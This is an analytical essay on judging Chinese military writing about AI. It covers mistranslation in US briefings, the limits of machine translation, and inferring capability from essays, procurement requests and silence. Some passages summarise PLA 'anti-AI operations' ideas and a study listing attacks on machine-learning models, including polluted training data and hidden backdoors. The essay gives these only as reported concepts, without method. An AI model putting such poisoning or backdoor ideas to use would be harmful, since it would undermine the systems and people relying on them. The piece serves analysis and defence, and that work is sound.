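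### Which passage

In Issue 7 of *OE Watch*, Major Kevin Kusumoto covers a June 2025 exercise in which the Chinese aircraft carriers *Liaoning* and *Shandong* trained in the Western Pacific at the same time. He includes excerpts from two Chinese articles, but much of the text under the source references is summary. One sentence reads "Guam is portrayed as the strategic centerpiece" of American containment, and a commentator would not write that way about his own argument. In the other excerpt, a Chinese naval expert concludes "by linking this development to China's historical narrative", which is how an American analyst would describe the expert's argument.

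That second phrase comes from the excerpt of a *Global Times* article. Kusumoto calls the paper an English-language daily, though the article he cites is in Chinese. *中国双航母首次在西太演练* (Guo, 2025) appears to be the same article on the newspaper's own site. *OE Watch* links to a copy on a platform run by the Chinese company Baidu, and that copy may differ slightly in wording. The differences below are probably too large to be explained by this, and most make the Chinese navy sound stronger or more threatening.

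| In Guo's article | Closer translation | In *OE Watch* |
|---|---|---|
| 军事专家表示 | "military experts said" | Left out, so that their opinion becomes a fact |
| 航母编队体系作战能力 | the carrier formations' ability to fight as a system | "the PLA Navy's capabilities" |
| 可以提高……生存能力 | "can raise" survivability | the exercise reflects "improvements in fleet survivability" |
| 会发挥更重要的作用 | "will play a more important role" | "will be essential" |
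| 未来可在更远的距离打击敌人 | "in future can strike the enemy at a greater distance" | Not in the excerpt; in the commentary, "allowing the PLA Navy to strike targets at greater distances" |
| 御敌于国门之外 | "keeping the enemy outside the country's gates" | Not in the excerpt; in the commentary, "overall combat capabilities" |

The expert, Zhang Junshe, was making a general point about survivability when two carriers work together, but in the English version he seems to be reporting what the Chinese navy has achieved. Kusumoto also left out the facts that are easiest to check, the positions Japan's defence ministry gave for the ships. The ministry placed the *Shandong* near Okinotorishima and the *Liaoning* south-west of Minamitorishima, two islands roughly 1,900 kilometres apart.

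The other excerpt is from Du Wenlong, a retired senior colonel writing on Baidu's platform. It includes the claim that China could "theoretically" turn Guam into a "waste island" in a short time. A large pull quote on the item's first page has what looks like the same sentence, but with "wasted island" and without "theoretically". Someone either added the word to the excerpt or dropped it from the pull quote, and only the Chinese original would show which. The commentary also drops a condition. In the excerpt, American forward deployment is "shrinking significantly" if Chinese carriers can operate near Guam, whereas in the commentary Du argues that the exercise shows it is shrinking significantly.

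The last paragraph of Du's excerpt begins with China's defence ministry calling the exercise legal and routine. The next sentences predict more such operations and describe the trip towards Guam as merely "testing the waters". Kusumoto attributes this prediction to Du, probably correctly, but the excerpt could equally be read as the ministry announcing government plans.

Kusumoto has the main event right. *PLA Navy Shifts Training Focus from Near-Shore to Blue-Water Operations* (Chen and Tang, 2025) also reports that two carrier groups deployed together beyond the first island chain for the first time, and that a Chinese carrier passed the second chain for the first time. But readers can no longer check his commentary against the source's own words, which is the purpose of an excerpt. If the analyst wrote both the excerpt and the commentary, they will naturally agree, so their agreement doesn't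 show that the commentary is accurate.

Quoting a few phrases exactly and linking to the original is less ambitious and works better. Morris, Gao and Wei (2025), in *PLA Watch #6*, summarise the same exercise in their own words, but they quote Tang Hua, an academic at Xiamen University, and link to the article. Readers who follow the link to Huanqiu's *解放军双航母前出西太 美航母紧急回援* can see that the phrase translated as "strategic balance" is *zhanlüe taishi* (战略态势), which is closer to "strategic situation". They can also see that Tang praises the carrier formations, not the whole navy as in the newsletter. Readers can catch a bigger error from the newsletter alone. Morris and colleagues write that both carriers were beyond the second island chain, which runs from Japan through Guam, but Okinotorishima, where they put the *Shandong*, lies well inside it.

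CSIS makes checking even easier by printing the original Chinese beneath the English in its translations. Doing the same in *OE Watch* would add a few lines to each item.

### Which words

The best-documented mistranslation of a Chinese military text largely concerns one verb, "will". In March 2005, the US National Air and Space Intelligence Center (NASIC) highlighted a Chinese sentence in a box in its report on threats to American satellites. NASIC translated the sentence to mean that China "will" monitor foreign satellite technology and watch "progress made in military use of space while actively developing ASAT systems".

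Kulacki and Wright (2005), in *New Questions About U.S. Intelligence on China*, found the article that the sentence almost certainly came from and retranslated it. NASIC had translated *ying* ("should") as "will" and *junbei kongzhi* ("arms control") as "military use of space". It had also cut the final clause, which gives the purpose of these steps as helping to settle on a response in good time. The Chinese authors were recommending that China develop the weapons and monitor arms-control talks because it had not yet decided what to do. NASIC's version omitted the talks and presented China as having already decided.

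NASIC gave no reference, and the original was found only because outsiders looked for it, as Arms Control Wonk's *Zhang Liying* (2005) recounts. Kulacki and Wright searched databases holding more than 23 million articles and found 182 publications from the academy named in the box, only one of which dealt with anti-satellite weapons. Its lead author was a junior instructor at a school that mainly trained junior artillery officers, so the text was a poor choice as well as badly translated.

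It is less clear whether the box changed anyone's mind. Kulacki and Wright suggest that NASIC may have been the source for the Pentagon's 2005 claim about China's plans for such weapons, but the Pentagon did not name its source. The claim looked sound after the 2007 test, but only by luck if it was based on this translation.

*Ying* has a clear meaning, but *yao* (要) can mean "must", "want to" or "be going to". A translator could therefore read a sentence about drones that attack without an operator as an order, a wish or a forecast.

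Chinese sentences also often have no stated subject, and English needs one. Kulacki and Wright put "China" in brackets in their translation to show that they had supplied it. Hurst's item on anti-AI operations shows how a subject can be added without brackets. In her excerpt from *PLA Daily*, the author explains how one would mislead an enemy's models but names no unit or laboratory doing so. A Tencent article published a few days later, which appears to draw on that essay, describes the PLA as "researching" such methods. The *OE Watch* headline, "China Develops Capabilities for Anti-AI Operations", presents as under way what the essay described only as possible.

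Newspapers also attribute work to a larger group than the one that produced it. The headline of Chen's *PLA scientists propose a plan to destroy US carrier groups* attributes the proposal to scientists, but the line below it attributes it to "China's military". Sometimes a paper refers to its subject indirectly. In *Research on Integrated Defense Against Precision Strikes by the Powerful Enemy* (Zhang, Sun and Hu, 2026), the "powerful enemy" is the United States.

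Some terms have an obvious English translation that loses a distinction. In CCTV News' *“双航母编队”与“两支航母编队”有何区别* (2025), the commentator Wei Dongxu explains that a "dual-carrier formation" (双航母编队) merges two carriers into one force. They sail close together with rearranged escorts, and an aircraft from one can land on the other in an emergency. "Two carrier formations" (两支航母编队) can be in different seas. The experts in *Global Times* said the June exercise was the merged kind. Yet Japan reported the ships far apart, and Fan and Liu's *双航母编队首提“互为对手实战对抗”展现了何种能力* cites a later Xinhua report that the two formations had acted as each other's opponents. They may well have merged on other days. By Zhang Junshe's account, the merged kind is much harder to command, so the distinction matters when judging the Chinese navy's skill, but an English reader who saw only "dual-carrier" wouldn't know there was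 a question.

A translator can also get every word right and still mislead. Kulacki (2024), in *How to Avoid Misunderstanding Chinese Nuclear Weapons Policy*, describes a colleague who heard that China would speed up its "strategic deterrent capabilities" and assumed this meant nuclear weapons, but Chinese military writers also call conventional missiles and anti-satellite weapons "strategic". The term "island chain" causes similar trouble. Erickson and Wuthnow (2016), in *Barriers, Springboards and Benchmarks*, find that US government reports treat the chains narrowly, as lines for keeping American forces out, while the title lists three ways Chinese writers think of them. Saying that a carrier "breached" a barrier, rather than passed a benchmark, can make it sound as if the carrier has started a war when it has only sailed further than before.

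The most misleading word for anyone monitoring military AI may be *zizhu* (自主). It means "autonomous" when it describes a drone that steers itself, but in a phrase such as *zizhu yanfa* (自主研发) it means that a Chinese firm developed the product itself. An analyst who searches for autonomous weapons and reads every *zizhu* as "autonomous" will mistake domestically developed products for autonomous ones. The Russian word *kontrol'* can also mislead, because it often means checking or monitoring, while English readers would expect "control" to include the power to stop something. A promise of human *kontrol'* over a weapon might therefore be weaker than the translation "human control" suggests.

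Translators have no good way to render slogans. "Keeping the enemy outside the country's gates" sounds quaint, but "overall combat capabilities" loses the claim that the navy is defending China. Idioms are also hard to translate outside military writing. According to Pearls and Irritations' *‘Hawkish’ interpretations rise as US-China discourse gets lost in translation*, many Chinese commenters suspect that a trade negotiator's reported threat of "hellfire" was really the stock phrase *wan huo zi fen*, "those who play with fire will get burned", though nobody has shown that they are right.

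Kulacki, who appears in several of these cases, works for an advocacy group critical of American nuclear policy. He was checking claims that made China look dangerous, so he would have been less likely to come across a translation that made it look harmless. *Xi Jinping's Thoughts on China's Nuclear Weapons* (Kulacki and Rust, 2024) also disputes a *New York Times* claim that Chinese strategists see nuclear weapons as a potential "sword". *Some Things You Need to Know About that New York Times Article* (Kulacki, 2024) acknowledges that parsing language is less objective than looking at satellite pictures. Kulacki and Wright wrote in 2005 that they did not know how widespread the problems were, so these cases also can't show how often mistranslation happens.

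### What machine translation changes

Language models translate Chinese and Russian quickly and cheaply, but their fluency can hide errors. Older programs tended to produce garbled English where they failed, so analysts could see which passages to check. A language model can turn "China should develop" into "China will develop", supply a missing subject without putting it in brackets, or leave out a clause, and the English still reads well.

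Some errors also survive the usual checks. Translating NASIC's sentence back into Chinese would probably have exposed the first mistake, because "will" would not have come back as *ying*. It would not have exposed the problem with *zizhu*, because "autonomous" translates straight back to 自主. Agreement from a second model is also weak confirmation, because both models may have learned the same habits from the same texts, much as circular reports share a source.

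An analyst could not judge from a general accuracy score how far to trust a model on this material. NASIC's translation got much of its sentence right and might have scored respectably. A more useful test would use several hundred sentences from Chinese and Russian military writing in which the meaning depends on a verb, a subject or a term of art. Specialists would settle the correct reading of each, and the score would be how often a model preserved it. Someone at NASIC dropped the reference to arms control from a sentence about it, so human translators should take the test too.

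Until then, someone has to check the original. This takes less time than it sounds. Guo's whole article is about a page long, and most of the serious errors occur in a few places: the verb behind every "will" and "can", the speaker's name, any subject the translator added, and the word the commentary depends on. A reader with only a little Chinese could have a model set the two texts side by side, sentence by sentence, and then look up those words in a dictionary.

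Models may prove more useful for selection than for quotation. No analyst will read 2,000 articles to find out how typical a quoted one is, but a model can roughly translate them all and sort them by what they argue. Mistakes in single articles then matter less, provided they tend to cancel out. If the model regularly turns "should" into "will", they won't, and the count will contain NASIC's error on a far larger scale. Before trusting the count, an editor would want someone who reads the language to check about a hundred randomly chosen translations against the originals.

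## Inferring a capability from a text

Most readers of a briefing want to know what a foreign army can do. A faithful translation of a genuine article shows only what someone wrote, so the analyst has to infer the capability. The stages of adoption help show how large that inference is, because different public evidence fits each stage.

| Stage | Public evidence that fits it | What the evidence leaves open |
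|---|---|---|
| Discussed | Essays, textbooks, speeches | Whether anyone is working on the idea |
| Researched | Technical papers with methods and results, patents, dissertations | Whether the armed forces want the product |
| Requested | RFPs | Whether any supplier can deliver it |
| Contracted | Contract award notices | Whether the supplier delivered and the product works |
| Tested | Reports and footage of trials and exercises | Whether it works outside a staged event, and whether units will get it |
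| Fielded | Repeated sightings with ordinary units, contracts for maintenance and training | How well it works and how crews use it |
| Used in combat | Wreckage, captured equipment, footage from both sides | How common it is, and how much the software did without a person |

Armies don't always go through the stages in this order. A brigade at war may fit new software to its drones and fly them before its ministry has written a request, and a company may test a prototype at its own expense years before it wins a contract. The stages are still a useful framework. Kania (2021) also considers the PLA's progress through "stages of military innovation" when studying its theories and programmes for intelligentized operations.

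The central error is to read evidence of one stage as proof of a later one, such as reporting an essay about drone swarms as a swarm programme, or a contract as a weapon. Armies discuss many things they never buy, but the error is easy to make because they usually discuss things before they buy them. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021) treats Chinese articles on the subject as part of an ongoing debate over how AI would change war, which is about as much as articles can support. It also forecasts that the PLA will adopt AI while the debate continues, which is sensible, but the articles don't prove it.

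Analysts can make the same mistake at a later stage, when a military displays a system in public. In *‘AI is the key to global power status’*, Desmarais (2026) reports that experts think the true extent of China's military AI remains unclear, despite displays of autonomous drones, AI-powered naval weapons and "robot dogs". Spectators can see that a robot dog walks, but not whether someone is steering it by remote control or whether any military unit has another like it.

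Careful verbs prevent many mistaken inferences about capability. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report for the security company Recorded Future, examines how Chinese military intelligence uses generative AI, software that produces content such as text and images. It concludes that the PLA has "demonstrated interest" in the technology, "designed" systems around it and "likely procured" it. Each verb describes a different stage, so a reader can accept the interest and still doubt the purchase.

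### The "anti-AI operations" item

Cindy Hurst's item on anti-AI operations, in the Foreign Military Studies Office's *OE Watch*, draws on a *PLA Daily* essay of 20 May 2025 and the Tencent article that followed it. The essay divides an enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and suggests ways to attack all three. Polluted data would mislead a model while it is learning or making a judgement. Irregular movements would confuse the software that plans a drone swarm's search. The PLA could attack computing power by destroying data centres and networks, or by using up their capacity with meaningless images, sound and radio noise.

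How far the PLA had got with any of this depends on which part of the item one reads.

| Part of the item | Wording | Stage it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpt from *PLA Daily* | Research on anti-AI warfare is "needed" | Discussed |
| Excerpt from Tencent | The PLA "is researching" how to confuse enemy AI | Researched |
| Executive summary | The PLA "is researching" ways to confuse, disrupt and disable it | Researched |
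| Commentary | The PLA "is focusing heavily" on it | Unclear, but more than discussed |
| Headline | "China Develops Capabilities" | Researched at least, and many readers will imagine something close to use |

In her commentary, Hurst is careful to write that the Tencent article "claims" this research is going on. The executive summary repeats the article's odd phrase about "mentally" confusing the enemy's AI, but omits the word "claims" and doesn't mention Tencent. An officer who reads only the summary therefore sees an anonymous internet writer's assertion presented as a US Army finding.

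Hurst also calls China's focus "growing", but the item gives no earlier level for comparison. The essay's Chinese title, which she prints in full, begins with the name of a regular *PLA Daily* column on intelligentized warfare. That column had already run to more than 70 instalments by April 2023, according to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One more article in a regular column is weak evidence of a new or special interest.

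Another American briefing, *PLA Watch #5* (Morris, Gao and Wei, 2025), described the same essay more accurately. It reports that the essay "calls for the development" of anti-AI strategies, which keeps them at the discussed stage. It also gives the essay's page number and names its authors, Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie; *OE Watch* omits both details. The briefing discusses the essay alongside six other articles on data that the newspaper published that month, which describe incompatible hardware and software, officers who still rely on intuition, and others who trust automated systems too much. An army's difficulty in using its own data doesn't rule out an ability to spoil an adversary's, but this background would have been useful in Hurst's commentary.

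The essay's drone example also reads more like a concept than a test result. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error from a score, or "reward", for what it does. A drone normally does this in training and then follows what it has learned. Irregular movements could confuse it because it had never encountered them, but they wouldn't ordinarily make its reward mechanism "invalid", the word used in the translation. Authors who had tried the attack would probably have explained the failure differently, and they might have given a number. This is only weak evidence, because the newspaper's simplification or the translation could also account for the wording.

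The claim that research is under way comes from the Tencent article, and most signs suggest that its writer had no source other than the essay. In the article's title, the PLA "discloses" three ways to counter AI, which sounds like a report on something the PLA had published. *OE Watch* dates the article to 25 May, but the article's web address contains the date 23 May, only three days after the essay. The excerpts from both texts cover data, algorithms and computing power in the same order, and use odd manoeuvres and a drone swarm as their example.

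The three headings alone prove little, since AI is commonly described as a combination of data, algorithms and computing power. The drone example is harder to explain as coincidence, although the Tencent writer seems to have reversed it. In the essay, irregular movements confuse an enemy's reconnaissance swarm. In the Tencent excerpt, the swarm itself performs "square dance-style" manoeuvres to trap an enemy's AI. The excerpt adds forged photographs of airports, electromagnetic pulse bombs and a comparison with nuclear deterrence. It doesn't name any laboratory, unit or trial, as a writer with inside knowledge might have done.

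The Tencent writer most likely rewrote the essay in a livelier style and changed "research is needed" to "the PLA is researching". This would be another case of circular reporting, on a smaller scale than the parasite satellite story. Anyone with both Chinese originals could test this in an afternoon by looking for shared phrases, as Kulacki and Wright did with the satellite story.

Hurst mixes the two texts, so readers of the commentary would struggle to notice the problem. She starts a paragraph with the Tencent article and then credits "the article" with the point about reward mechanisms, which is in the *PLA Daily* excerpt. The source reference describes Tencent as a huge technology company but names no author. Tencent's size has no bearing on whether an article on its website is right about the PLA.

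### How the analyst could defend the headline

Hurst could fairly reply that headlines have to be short, that "develops" can include early research, and that she printed the excerpts so readers could check. She could also cite evidence from elsewhere that the PLA has done more than talk. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025), by Peter Singer and Tye Graham, collects a good deal of it.

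Singer and Graham's best example is an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Red Force set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The Blue Force, which had AI-assisted targeting, fired at the decoys, gave away its own firing positions and lost more than half its fire units. Singer and Graham also cite a 2024 study in which PLA researchers listed ways to attack machine-learning models, including polluted data and hidden backdoors. They add that Chinese companies sell camouflage that works against several kinds of sensor, inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, and software that tests how easy a model is to fool.

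This evidence supports a later stage than the essay does, but mostly for physical deception. The exercise shows that the PLA has tested decoys against a force with AI-assisted targeting. Decoys also fool people, so Blue's defeat doesn't show that its AI failed. The 2024 study puts data pollution at the researched stage. The products show what companies hope to sell, and some of the listed software, such as Tencent Cloud's, is marketed for protecting a customer's own models.

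"Anti-AI operations" covers everything from using a rubber decoy of a radar truck to corrupting the data that an enemy's model learns from, and the PLA could be expert at using decoys but have little skill at corrupting data. The headline is defensible for decoys and jamming, but nothing here goes beyond research for the attacks on data and algorithms that take up much of the essay. "PLA Daily Authors Urge Research on Anti-AI Operations" would have been an accurate headline.

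Singer and Graham also go beyond their evidence when they write in Defense One that the PLA is "already putting these ideas into action". Their first example is a drone regiment that added real and fake targets to its drills in August 2023. That was 21 months before the essay appeared, so the regiment can't have been following it, although both may reflect older PLA thinking. The drill also taught pilots to see through decoys, and another example, a study of underwater drones, is about how to ignore acoustic decoys. Resisting deception is useful, but these examples aren't evidence that the PLA can deceive an enemy's AI.

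The same article contains a reassuring version of the error, which matters more for safety. Singer and Graham say human-in-the-loop command is still the PLA's "baseline". They cite Lieutenant General He Lei, who in 2024 urged tight limits on wartime AI and insisted that people keep authority over life-and-death decisions. His statement is good evidence that a senior officer publicly held this view, but it doesn't show what a drone unit does in an exercise, any more than an essay about data pollution shows that the PLA can pollute data. Readers tend to question alarming claims and accept comforting ones, so an analyst should apply the stages to both.

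Singer and Graham want American forces to train against real and fake targets in every major exercise. An army that relies on AI targeting should do this even if its rivals have only written about deception, but a plan to counter a particular Chinese system would need evidence that the system exists.

### Requests and contracts

Studies of military writing, such as the one by RAND (2026) on PLA publications up to mid-2025, are useful for learning what an armed force wants to achieve and what it thinks is holding it back. Procurement records are better evidence of action because a buyer who publishes an RFP, unlike an essayist, has normally had to settle on a need and describe it in enough detail for a supplier to price it.

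The largest public study of such requests comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They built the collection in several steps:

1. They started with a larger set of PLA procurement documents and used a list of keywords together with a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to decide which ones concerned AI.
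2. The model translated each document into English and extracted the main details of the project.
3. The researchers read a large subset themselves, looking for requests about command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. They went back to the Chinese text to check the translations.
4. They described the main themes and quoted from some of the requests.

One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. Others were for software to predict unrest and political tension from news and social media, recognise submarines by sonar, or calculate satellite orbits. Buyers also wanted a "deepfake" system that would gather video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and replace people's faces in videos. The researchers see a persistent effort to counter American strengths, especially at sea and in space.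 They also think decision-support systems appeal to the PLA because it distrusts its officers' judgement.

Many projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take these as signs that the projects were experiments and prototypes, and think the PLA published the requests partly to attract commercial firms outside the traditional arms industry. This would explain why some requests are surprisingly open about sensitive work, since a company that has never worked for the military needs to be told what the military wants. The researchers found no requests for major weapons, but public tenders are a poor place to look for those, and the dataset contains no classified documents.

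The targeting requests are the most relevant to human control. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a time, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the Chinese requests were about finding, fixing and tracking, and a few were about damage assessment. This is only weak evidence that people still choose the weapon and order the attack, because the study largely left out robots and autonomous vehicles, the machines that would be most likely to attack by themselves. CSET planned to cover those in later papers.

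One ambiguous word could also distort this part of the study. The researchers classed a request as targeting, not surveillance, if it mentioned a "target" or described a system for finding and tracking particular objects. The Chinese word is *mubiao* (目标), and *mubiao jiance* (目标检测) can mean "target detection" or simply "object detection", the ordinary computing term for finding things in an image. A request for a program that looks for debris near a satellite could use the same words as a request for one that helps to shoot the satellite down. Probasco and colleagues point out this ambiguity in the space requests. They also admit that some of the "algorithms" in those requests might be plain orbital mechanics, and that they included doubtful cases.

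Their definition of an AI-related document is also broad, covering anything that "may involve" developing or deploying AI, hardware that might run it, and the collection or labelling of data. This suits a search for leads, because a narrower definition would miss projects, but it makes the figure of 9,000 a poor measure of how much AI the PLA is buying. The researchers checked the model's translations and the details it extracted for only a subset of the documents, and they do not report its error rate.

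They chose not to count requests by task or technique, because many documents were vague or covered several at once. That is understandable, but it leaves the reader with "many", "several" and "a number of" instead of counts. If a later study finds "many" requests for submarine detection in 2026, readers won't be able to tell whether the number has doubled or halved.

Readers can't check the quotations either. The documents are no longer online, and the researchers don't cite them individually because the material is sensitive, though they invite questions.

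Probasco and colleagues call the collection a "wish list" and state that it doesn't reveal whether the PLA adopted anything. Even so, they sometimes treat requests as evidence of later stages, such as experimentation or use. They write that the requests show the PLA "is utilizing" a range of technologies to guard its bases and monitor individuals, and that it is "openly experimenting" with AI-enabled targeting. Both claims may well be true, but a request for 250 drones and 1,000 cameras shows only that someone wanted them, and an experiment can't start until a supplier has delivered something to test.

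*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, CSET, September 2025) covers 2,857 AI-related award notices that named 1,560 winning organisations. Probasco and colleagues cite the paper as showing that China's AI defence industry has become more diverse. Winners averaged fewer than two notices each, so the awards were spread widely. Monitoring only the big state arms groups would have missed many of them.

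An analyst who knows which company won the contract can then check its website, patents, job advertisements and any later contracts for repairs or training. The company may still deliver late or not at all, and the buyer may leave the product unused after a disappointing trial.

Dividing 2,857 awards by 9,000 requests does not give the share of requests that led to contracts. The larger collection mixes formal tenders with requests for quotations and early announcements of an intention to buy, so a single purchase can appear more than once. The PLA may also not publish every award. To find the real share, someone would have to match each request to its own award notice.

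Probasco and colleagues also found in the requests that the PLA wanted advanced chips from the American companies NVIDIA and AMD, and wanted to deploy language models that Chinese firms such as DeepSeek had trained on American hardware. They concluded that looser export controls would help the PLA, and planned a separate study of its demand for American chips. So far this is evidence of demand, and it would take delivery records or photographs of the machines to show that the chips arrived.

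They also cite DeepSeek, which was founded only in 2023, as evidence that the PLA didn't always insist on suppliers with three years in business, a condition in many of the requests. This doesn't quite follow, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so an older contractor could have installed one and met the condition. Haver's conclusions on generative AI are similar to CSET's, but if both rest partly on the same public tenders, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

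### How far evidence should move the odds

An analyst can put a rough size on these inferences with a standard rule of probability. It works with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10%, for example, is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

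For example, an analyst might assess the claim that at least one PLA unit has fielded software to corrupt the training data of an enemy's targeting AI. All numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. The analyst gives the claim a starting probability of 10% and then finds one of the following.

| New evidence | Chance of seeing it if the software is fielded | Chance of seeing it if not | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
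|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay in *PLA Daily* urging research | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 12% |
| RFP for such software | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 22% |
| Award notice for such software | 40% | 8% | 5 | 36% |
| Contract to maintain it for named units | 20% | 1% | 20 | 69% |

For the essay, multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 1.2 gives 1.2 to 9, a probability of about 12%. The essay raises the odds only slightly because an army would probably let its officers write about such software whether or not it had any, especially if its newspaper had a regular column on future war. The award notice is less likely than the essay to appear if the claim is true, because the PLA could keep the contract secret. But it moves the odds further, because such a notice would be unusual if the PLA had no such software in service.

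Ratios can be multiplied only when each piece of evidence adds something new. If the Tencent article merely retells the essay, it would have appeared whether or not the PLA had the software, so its ratio is 1 and it doesn't change the probability. An analyst who gave every retelling a ratio of 1.2 would reach 41% after ten of them, higher than the probability from the award notice. With 70 copies, roughly the number Kulacki and Wright found of the parasite-satellite story, the odds would be nearly 39,000 to 1 in favour. An award also usually follows a request for the same product, so multiplying their ratios of 2.5 and 5 to reach a probability of 58% would count one purchase twice.

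An analyst's prior, the probability they assign before seeing the evidence, matters as much as the evidence. With the same award notice, an analyst who began at 1% would end at about 5%, and one who began at 50% would end at 83%. They could argue at length about the notice when they actually disagree about their priors. If they write their priors down, they can at least see where they disagree.

The ratios are also easy to get wrong. If the "award notice" is only a document that a language model flagged as possibly relevant, an analyst might expect to see one 20% of the time even if the PLA had fielded nothing. The ratio then falls from 5 to 2, and the resulting probability from 36% to 18%. Better ratios would have to come from history. An analyst could list systems that China went on to field and ideas that it dropped, then count how often essays, requests and contracts had appeared beforehand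 for each group.

A genuine award notice makes it almost certain that the PLA has contracted for the software. In this example, though, the chance that a unit has fielded it is only 36%, so an analyst who reports it as fielded based on the notice alone will be wrong nearly two times in three.

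## Silence, secrecy and deception

An analyst can assess an essay or an award notice, but often there is no such document on a subject. A briefing on the PLA might run for a year without an item on drones that attack without a person's approval, and its readers would have to decide whether that absence was reassuring.

If a briefing doesn't mention a particular kind of drone, the PLA may not have any, or it may be keeping them secret. It may have mentioned them on a website that nobody outside China can open. Or perhaps nobody at the briefing looked, because the analyst who followed drones had left and the others were busy with aircraft carriers. The reader can't tell which explanation is right, and the omission is good news only if the PLA has no such drones.

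Outsiders can occasionally tell which explanation for a silence is right. China's Ministry of Science and Technology was due to publish a five-year plan for science and innovation in 2022 but decided to keep it secret, according to *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China*, a report by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies the country. An analyst could safely assume that China was still planning its science. With drones, an analyst lacks such background knowledge and has to estimate how likely it was that news would have got out.

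The rule for updating odds also applies when the evidence is silence. In an invented example, an analyst thinks it 50% likely that the PLA is buying a certain kind of drone software, and a year passes without a tender. For simplicity, the example assumes that no tender would appear if the PLA were not buying.

| Situation | Chance that the analyst would see a tender if the PLA is buying | Chance of silence if it is buying | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a silent year |
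|---|---|---|---|---|
| The PLA usually advertises such purchases, and the analyst can read all the sites | 80% | 20% | 0.2 | 17% |
| The PLA usually advertises them, but the analyst can open only a quarter of the sites | 20% | 80% | 0.8 | 44% |
| The PLA nearly always keeps them secret | 2% | 98% | 0.98 | 49% |

Finding no record of a purchase is evidence that the PLA didn't make it when the PLA advertises its purchases where the analyst can look, but it is very weak evidence when the PLA keeps them secret. If nobody looked, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and an analyst who started at 50% should stay there.

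### The missing fission papers

In the drone example, silence can only make the claim less likely, but it can make a claim more likely when people used to publish on a subject and then stopped. The classic case is that of the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, which the historian David Holloway describes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994).

In 1940 Flerov and a colleague, Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without anything hitting them. They announced it in the American journal *Physical Review*. By early 1942 Flerov was an air force lieutenant in Voronezh, where he went to the university library to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading Western nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and had made the subject secret, and in April 1942 he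 wrote to Stalin to say so.

He was right. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to send their fission papers to a committee, which kept the sensitive ones out of print.

The inference worked mainly because Flerov knew how much physicists normally published on fission. They had published about a hundred papers in the year after its discovery, and they had reason to continue because their careers depended on being first. Flerov could still read the journals, which continued to print other kinds of physics, so a broken postal service didn't explain the missing fission papers. As a specialist, he also knew why a government might want to keep fission research secret.

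Still, his case was weaker than the outcome makes it look. Many Western physicists had left their laboratories to work on radar, which would have reduced the number of fission papers even without a bomb project. He also could not tell from the silence how far the Americans had got. They did not achieve a chain reaction until December 1942. Spies in Britain had told Moscow in 1941 about British work on a bomb, so it could check his idea against their reports, and the letter may have made little difference on its own.

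The same reasoning applies to more recent gaps in Chinese statistics. China's Ministry of Civil Affairs normally publishes its quarterly figures within about three months. According to Li (2026), in *China's 'Reverse Firewall'*, it did not release those for the last quarter of 2022, when Covid was spreading rapidly, until 9 June 2023, and it left out the number of cremations. In August 2023 the statistics bureau suspended publication of its youth unemployment rate just after the rate hit a record high. MERICS sees political motives in the timing but acknowledges that the bureau had real problems measuring the rate. A missing figure in a regular series is good evidence that something has changed, but the cause may be either an embarrassing number or a faulty method.

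An analyst monitoring military AI might watch for a Chinese laboratory that published six papers a year on drone swarms and then seems to stop. But the papers could be missing from the analyst's searches because the database stopped giving foreigners access.

### How China has narrowed access

China's central government became more open in Xi Jinping's first years in power, then less so. According to MERICS, the State Council, China's cabinet, published 88% of its top-level documents in 2015 and 68% in 2022. Disclosure of documents on science and innovation began to fall after 2017.

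Restrictions aimed at foreigners came later. In March 2023 CSET, which compiled the collection of PLA procurement requests, received notice that its access to China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a large academic database, would change. The cuts followed in April, according to The China Project's July 2023 article *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty*. CNKI had about 1,600 institutional users outside mainland China. Its international users lost access to master's and doctoral theses, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and the national census.

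Company registries restricted foreign access at about the same time. From April, Qichacha asked visitors for a Chinese phone number, which is hard for a foreigner to get because the authorities link each number to an identity card. A rival registry, Tianyancha, could be reached only from internet addresses in mainland China. Overseas users also lost access to Wind, a financial data service. An analyst who has found the company that won a PLA contract needs a registry to find out who owns that company.

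These losses make alarming claims much harder to check. Kulacki and Wright needed a large Chinese database to test the parasite-satellite story as they did. A single frightening article can start a scare, but showing that the article is untypical requires access to the whole collection.

On 8 February 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released measures on military information online. According to *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (Morris, 2026), they forbid people to produce, copy or spread military secrets, defence industry secrets or other undisclosed information. Citing CNN, Morris adds that the ban covers weapons tests, exercises, deployments and the structure and abilities of units, unless the PLA has officially disclosed them. The measures apply to individual social media users as well as companies.

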